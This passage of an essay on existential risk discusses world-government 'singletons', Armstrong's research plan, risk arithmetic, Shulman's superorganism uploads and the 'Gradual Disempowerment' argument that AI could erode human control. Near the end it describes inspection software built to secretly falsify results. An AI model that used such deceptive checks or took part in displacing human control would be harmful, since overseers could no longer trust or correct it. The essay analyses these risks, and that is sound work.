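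A temporary overseer would only postpone posthuman selection, unless a successor took over. The delay could still be valuable if people used it to find out whether selection leads to disaster.

### Armstrong's research plan

Goertzel described his essay as a "call to brains", asking others to analyse the idea and look for alternatives. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, who developed the model of AI races with Bostrom and Shulman, offered a method for doing so in *Singleton*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post is a research plan that he hoped social scientists would improve and carry out.

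Armstrong thought that a world government, or at least much more global coordination, would reduce most of the large existential risks. The danger of nuclear war would fade, the world would have a single strategy for pandemics, and regulating synthetic biology or AI would become conceivable. The exception was a stable world tyranny with mass surveillance, which would itself be an existential disaster. Whether to support unification therefore depended on how likely that tyranny was.

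By Armstrong's modest standard, a singleton would be a good result if it governed no worse than today's developed democracies. Nearly everybody would prefer a democratic world government to a despotic one, so researchers could study the odds of a good result without first agreeing on an ideal. Anyone aiming for a libertarian or socialist paradise would have to estimate both the chance of reaching it and the chance that it would be a paradise, and Armstrong thought its supporters would be the worst judges of whether it would be one. He also expected a democratic singleton to be a transitional stage before AI or some other radical technology changed everything.

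That last assumption makes Armstrong's question different from Bostrom's. No present-day democracy has had to decide what to do about uploads, so a world government could meet his standard for a century and then let them copy themselves without limit. Armstrong compares the risk of tyranny with the risks of war, disease and dangerous technology. Anyone worried about selection would have to add that risk to the comparison.

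Armstrong wanted to start with history. He set popular revolutions aside, because a tyranny with total surveillance could probably prevent them, and looked for other kinds of change. Democracies have turned into tyrannies, as in Germany and Italy between the wars. Dictatorships have softened from within, as the Soviet Union and China did after Stalin and Mao, and partial democracies such as nineteenth-century Britain have become fuller ones. From an admittedly informal look at these cases, he drew three tentative conclusions:

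- Dictatorships are not very stable, so there is no general tendency for governments to end up as one.
- Regimes are especially likely to get worse just after a dramatic or violent transition.
- After the first few generations of leaders, a severe turn for the worse becomes unlikely.

The first conclusion is encouraging, but it is based on dictatorships that had neighbours. Armstrong recognised this problem and asked whether Britain would have become more democratic without revolutionary France nearby. He thought it might have done so faster, or not at all. He suggested studying isolated societies, such as Tokugawa Japan, the heart of the Roman Empire when its citizens felt no outside threat, and remote villages, where everybody watches everybody else much as a surveillance state might. None of these is a large, isolated and recent democracy, which is the case he most needed.

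Armstrong did not trust experts to fill the gap, because the psychologist Philip Tetlock had found that political experts forecast poorly, that those with one big idea do worse than those with many small ones, and that some simple algorithms beat both. He proposed instead a set of small models, each covering one question, such as how governments move in and out of periods of repression or what can change a regime when everyone knows that revolution is impossible. Researchers would fit each model to some countries and test it on others. They would fix their procedures beforehand, since otherwise they could combine the models to get whatever answer they liked.

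Countries that had stopped partway down a slippery slope would be especially useful to study. Britain had installed many security cameras without becoming a tyranny, and Armstrong wanted to know why, and whether that would last.

A commenter objected that someone outside the field should first learn what its experts already know. Armstrong's plan includes a literature review, but the complaint is reasonable, because political scientists had for decades been collecting data on how dictatorships end.

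### What one government would inherit

Another commenter questioned the benefits that Armstrong took for granted. Unification would automatically remove only conflicts between states, and these would probably reappear as conflicts between groups within one state. Existing governments already face secession, revolution, ethnic violence and terrorism, and a world government would rule a more varied population than any of them. Governments also mishandle disasters as predictable as earthquakes along known faults, so the commenter saw little reason to expect a world government to manage a pandemic well.

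The reply on LessWrong compared forests with fisheries. Many countries manage their forests decently, while overfishing has devastated the seas, and the main difference seemed to be that fish cross borders. Someone answered that a government can assign each logging company a plot and make it responsible for replanting, whereas fishing quotas are hard to enforce even within one country. Both differences probably matter, and a world government would remove the borders but would still have to enforce the quotas.

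Somebody else argued that warring political parties are less dangerous than warring states. That is usually true, but civil wars can be as deadly as wars between states. The Taiping war in nineteenth-century China probably killed at least 20 million people, about as many as the First World War.

By Bostrom's definition, a government that could not put down a rebellion would not be a singleton. But the practical problem remains, because people might accept the danger of founding a world government and end up with one too weak to control selection.

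One reader suggested a narrower authority that would deal only with existential risks. It could collect taxes without being a sovereign state, as the medieval Church had collected tithes across warring kingdoms. Countries might even go to war while it continued to inspect dangerous research, much as nuclear powers have fought wars without using nuclear weapons. Such a limited authority would carry less risk of tyranny and be easier to establish. But controlling selection would require countries to slow their own growth, and countries at war would be very reluctant to do that.

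### The comparison in numbers

Neither Goertzel nor Armstrong put numbers on the comparison, but an invented example shows how it might work. In this example, an attempt to build a singleton carries a 20% chance of a catastrophic war, which was Hanson's main worry, and a singleton built without a war has a 10% chance of going permanently bad. The chance of escaping both is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so the total risk is 28%. If all the disasters are equally bad, the attempt is worthwhile only if selection without a singleton has a more than 28% chance of ending in disaster.

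| Chance of catastrophic war | Chance that the singleton goes bad | Selection must be likelier than this to end in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 28% |
| 10% | 10% | 19% |
| 20% | 5% | 24% |
| 20% | 25% | 40% |
| 50% | 10% | 55% |

The fourth row uses Caplan's 25% probability of a lasting totalitarian government if the world became a single country. The two risks are also unlikely to be independent. If Armstrong is right that regimes tend to go wrong after violent transitions, a singleton founded by force would have a high number in both columns.

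The example also assumes that a good singleton would always control selection. If it had a 50% chance of failing, creating one would be worth the risk only if selection was more than 44% likely to end in disaster. If it was certain to fail, no probability of disaster would justify creating one.

A singleton might also prevent nuclear war and engineered pandemics, so the risk from selection need not be as high to justify one. If war and pandemics have a 15% chance of ending in disaster in a divided world, and a singleton would eliminate that risk, selection needs to be only about 15% likely to end in disaster.

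Armstrong thought researchers should set aside proposed improvements to a singleton unless they change whether having one is better than having none. Many people want safeguards such as complete transparency, so that citizens can watch the government as closely as it watches them. Let A be a singleton with the safeguard, B one without it, and X the option of having no singleton. Even if A is better than B, both could be better than X or both could be worse. The safeguard affects the decision only if A is better than X and X is better than B.

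In the example, if transparency halves the chance of the singleton going bad, from 10% to 5%, the total risk falls from 28% to 24%. By Armstrong's rule, transparency matters only if selection has between a 24% and a 28% chance of ending in disaster. Below that range nobody should build a singleton, and above it they should build one even without transparency. A commenter called the rule overstated, because people who do build a singleton have every reason to want a better one, especially if its first constitution is likely to last. The commenter has a good point, since cutting the risk of losing the whole future by four percentage points is an enormous gain even if it doesn't affect whether to go ahead. Armstrong's rule is a sensible way to decide what to research first, but it is a poor guide to designing a constitution.

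The disasters may also differ in how bad they are. The next table keeps the risks at 20% and 10% and changes one judgement at a time.

| Judgement | Selection must be likelier than this to end in disaster |
|---|---|
| All three disasters are equally bad | 28% |
| The war destroys only a tenth of the future's value, and the survivors still face selection | 12% |
| Permanent tyranny is twice as bad as the others | 36% |
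| Selection is half as bad as the others | 56% |

People are most likely to disagree about the last row, because Bostrom's disasters include a world where worthwhile lives survive as a shrinking minority. Someone who thought that outcome less than 28% as bad as a catastrophic war or a permanent tyranny would reject the singleton even if selection were certain to produce it, so no amount of Armstrong's historical research could change that person's mind.

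### Whether a singleton could keep control

A singleton has no outside rivals, but its population keeps changing, and those changes could affect the people or machines in charge. In the 2004 paper, Bostrom treats the hardest case, an authority spread across the stars, as a technical problem. The singleton would give every colonising probe a desire to obey the law and would require stricter checks on new probes as technology improved, so that the chance of defection approached zero.

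That condition is not quite strong enough. Suppose the chance that somebody defects is 1/2 in the first generation, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third, and so on. It approaches zero, but the chance that nobody has defected after *n* generations is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × *n*/(*n* + 1) = 1/(*n* + 1),

which approaches zero as well. Defection would be certain in the long run. The chance has to fall quickly enough for the sum over all generations to stay small. If it started at 1% and halved each time, the total would never exceed 2%. But the number of probes grows with every generation, so the chance that any single probe defects would have to fall faster still.

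But a few defections might be tolerable. By the earlier estimate, settling the universe takes about 73 doublings. If one probe in 10,000 defected, and defectors spread no faster than anyone else, they and their descendants would end up with about 0.7% of the stars. The danger is a defector that spreads faster or attacks its neighbours.

### Uploads that would die for one another

Carl Shulman, who had defended singletons in the 2008 debate, thought that uploads might make one easier to establish. In a January 2010 talk at Oxford, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he compared certain groups of software minds to social insects. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) sets out the argument and uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related uploads whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for its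 shared aims.

Selection would favour such groups because they could delete members freely. An employer could save an upload at its most alert, copy it for each short job and delete the copy afterwards. Members of a superorganism would accept this as routine, unlike uploads that cared about their own survival. The group could also train copies of the same worker in thousands of different ways and keep only the best result. With wages at subsistence, uploads that refused to work like this might not be able to afford to exist.

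The same method would produce loyalty. A government could test one upload exhaustively, save it, and staff its army, police and civil service with copies, replacing each with a new copy before it had a chance to change its mind. This would largely remove Caplan's problem of disloyal successors. Shulman writes that such a force could enforce a liberal constitution or an "appalling and permanent totalitarianism". He concludes that superorganisms raise the risk of a bad singleton and lower the risk of endless competition.

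They might also make war more likely. Shulman imagines a surprise attack that destroys the enemy, whose retaliation kills 90% of the attackers. This would horrify ordinary people, but a superorganism could replace its dead as soon as it had built new computers.

On the other hand, uploads might be able to avoid war by inspecting one another. Two hostile powers could form joint inspection teams of copies from each side. The teams would send only short public messages and regularly return to an earlier saved state, so that they could not carry military secrets home. If enough powers joined, they would form a singleton without conquest.

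Shulman worried that, before a singleton formed, competition might already have produced uploads with values that present-day people would find repellent, and that those uploads would then write its constitution. He thought humanity might do best to choose and test the first uploads very carefully. On this view, a singleton is not enough, because one that forms late will only protect the results of earlier selection.

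Hanson disagreed with most of this in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He agreed that sharing values helps people coordinate, but pointed out that animals and human organisations share values mainly on a small scale, with teams more united than firms and firms more united than nations. He argued that copies that adapt to different jobs cannot easily merge what they have learned, so a group that keeps returning to one saved mind would innovate less. He also argued that uploads could get most of the gains through property, contracts and trade, for example by agreeing before each copy starts that it will end when it can no longer earn enough to cover its costs. Hanson thought Shulman had shown, at most, that organisations of uploads would be somewhat larger than human ones.

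If Hanson is right, uploads would not form a singleton on their own, and anyone who wanted one would have to negotiate or fight for it. But his alternative does not protect eudaemonic lives, because contracts under which copies end when they can no longer pay have the kind of efficiency Bostrom feared.

### Outlasting the competition

Shulman later argued that good lives might survive without a singleton. *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* (Assadi, 2023) traces the argument to a 2012 essay by Shulman. On this argument, people who want a future full of worthwhile lives can compete as ruthlessly as anyone until there is nothing left to compete for, and only then spend their resources on what they value.

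The earlier example of two types of upload shows the effect. Suppose that 98% of the population are ordinary uploads, 1% have given up leisure for good, and another 1% are patient altruists who have given it up for now. Both small groups multiply 1% faster per generation than the ordinary uploads. After 924 generations, the ordinary uploads have shrunk to about half a percent of the population, and the other two types each make up nearly half. The altruists can then return to leisure, if the race is over.

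A race to settle space might well end, because the universe is expanding and colonists can reach only a limited number of galaxies. Carrying an altruistic purpose could also delay them very little. If the extra instructions slowed a probe by one part in a trillion, it would be only a hundredth of a light-year behind after travelling ten billion light-years. This strengthens the remark from the 2008 debate that settling the universe might take too few generations for much selection.

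The patient altruists face two difficulties. Their values have to survive the long wait unchanged, even though mutants that never wanted to stop would grow at the same rate and could slowly accumulate. They also have to hold what they have won. A crowded upload economy on Earth has no end point comparable to reaching the last star, and a group that relaxed there would immediately start losing ground. Assadi therefore argues that a community can ignore its competitors once it is secure if defenders have a strong and lasting advantage over attackers, but that otherwise the altruists may have to postpone their good lives forever.

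### Three ways out

Assadi asks more generally how humanity could avoid what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming, which fed more people from the same land than hunting and gathering. Farmers therefore displaced or absorbed their neighbours, although early farmers were worse fed and had more disease. No one could have chosen otherwise, because the people affected had no way to decide together.

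He thinks modern life makes such pressures easy to overlook. Most people live well above subsistence, and technology changes too quickly for the institutions best suited to it to win out through selection. Both conditions may end if growth stops.

A world government, strong coordination among independent powers, or a strong defensive advantage could each prevent an evolutionary future. If nothing else can, its probability is at least

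P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

Assadi gives no figures. If the three probabilities were, for example, 70%, 60% and 60%, the result would be about 25%. The comparison with the 28% risk of a singleton should leave out the first factor, because the question is what would happen without a world government. That gives 36%. However, an evolutionary future need not be a disaster, and Assadi leaves open how good it would be. If half of such futures were disasters, the risk would be 18%, too low to justify a singleton. A singleton would be worth building only if more than about 78% of them were disasters.

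Assadi takes up the argument about fisheries with an example of coordination. In the 1970s, fishers at Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat moved one spot a day, so everybody had a turn at the good places, and the fishers enforced the system themselves. Great powers are harder to watch than neighbouring boats, but technology might help. States could put large deposits in escrow, which they would lose if they cheated, or build robots together to enforce a treaty.

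He also gives a reason to be careful with such machines. In 2015 a programming contest asked entrants to write software for nuclear inspections that looked legitimate but secretly falsified results. The winning program could make a detector identify an object as a warhead even if it contained very little nuclear material, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it still had.

Under Bostrom's broad definition, a coordination scheme strong enough to control selection permanently would itself be a singleton, so of Assadi's three ways out, only the defensive advantage is a real alternative to one. He is cautious about promoting a world government, because it might become a tyranny, and thinks that multilateral coordination may be more promising. Even a government that lasted a million years would rule for only a small part of the time the Earth has left. And if competition shapes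 history more than decisions do, people should doubt that they can stop it by making a good decision.

A similar problem could arise without any uploads. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that incremental progress in AI could erode human influence over the economy, culture and the state, even if no AI is hostile. These systems have served people reasonably well partly because they depended on people's work, participation and taxes. As AI replaces people, a firm or country that keeps humans in charge may fall behind those that do not.

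Kulveit and colleagues call for international coordination, comprehensive regulation, research and major changes in society. They ask for less than Bostrom did, but regulators would face the problem he described in 2004. Countries that were free to leave an agreement would be tempted to do so once it became expensive, and an agreement that no country could leave would go a long way towards being a singleton.

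*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this kind of scenario for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their power. Mass unemployment or the loss of political rights might provoke enough resistance to interrupt that progress. But a country whose citizens forced it to slow down would still have to persuade its rivals to do the same.
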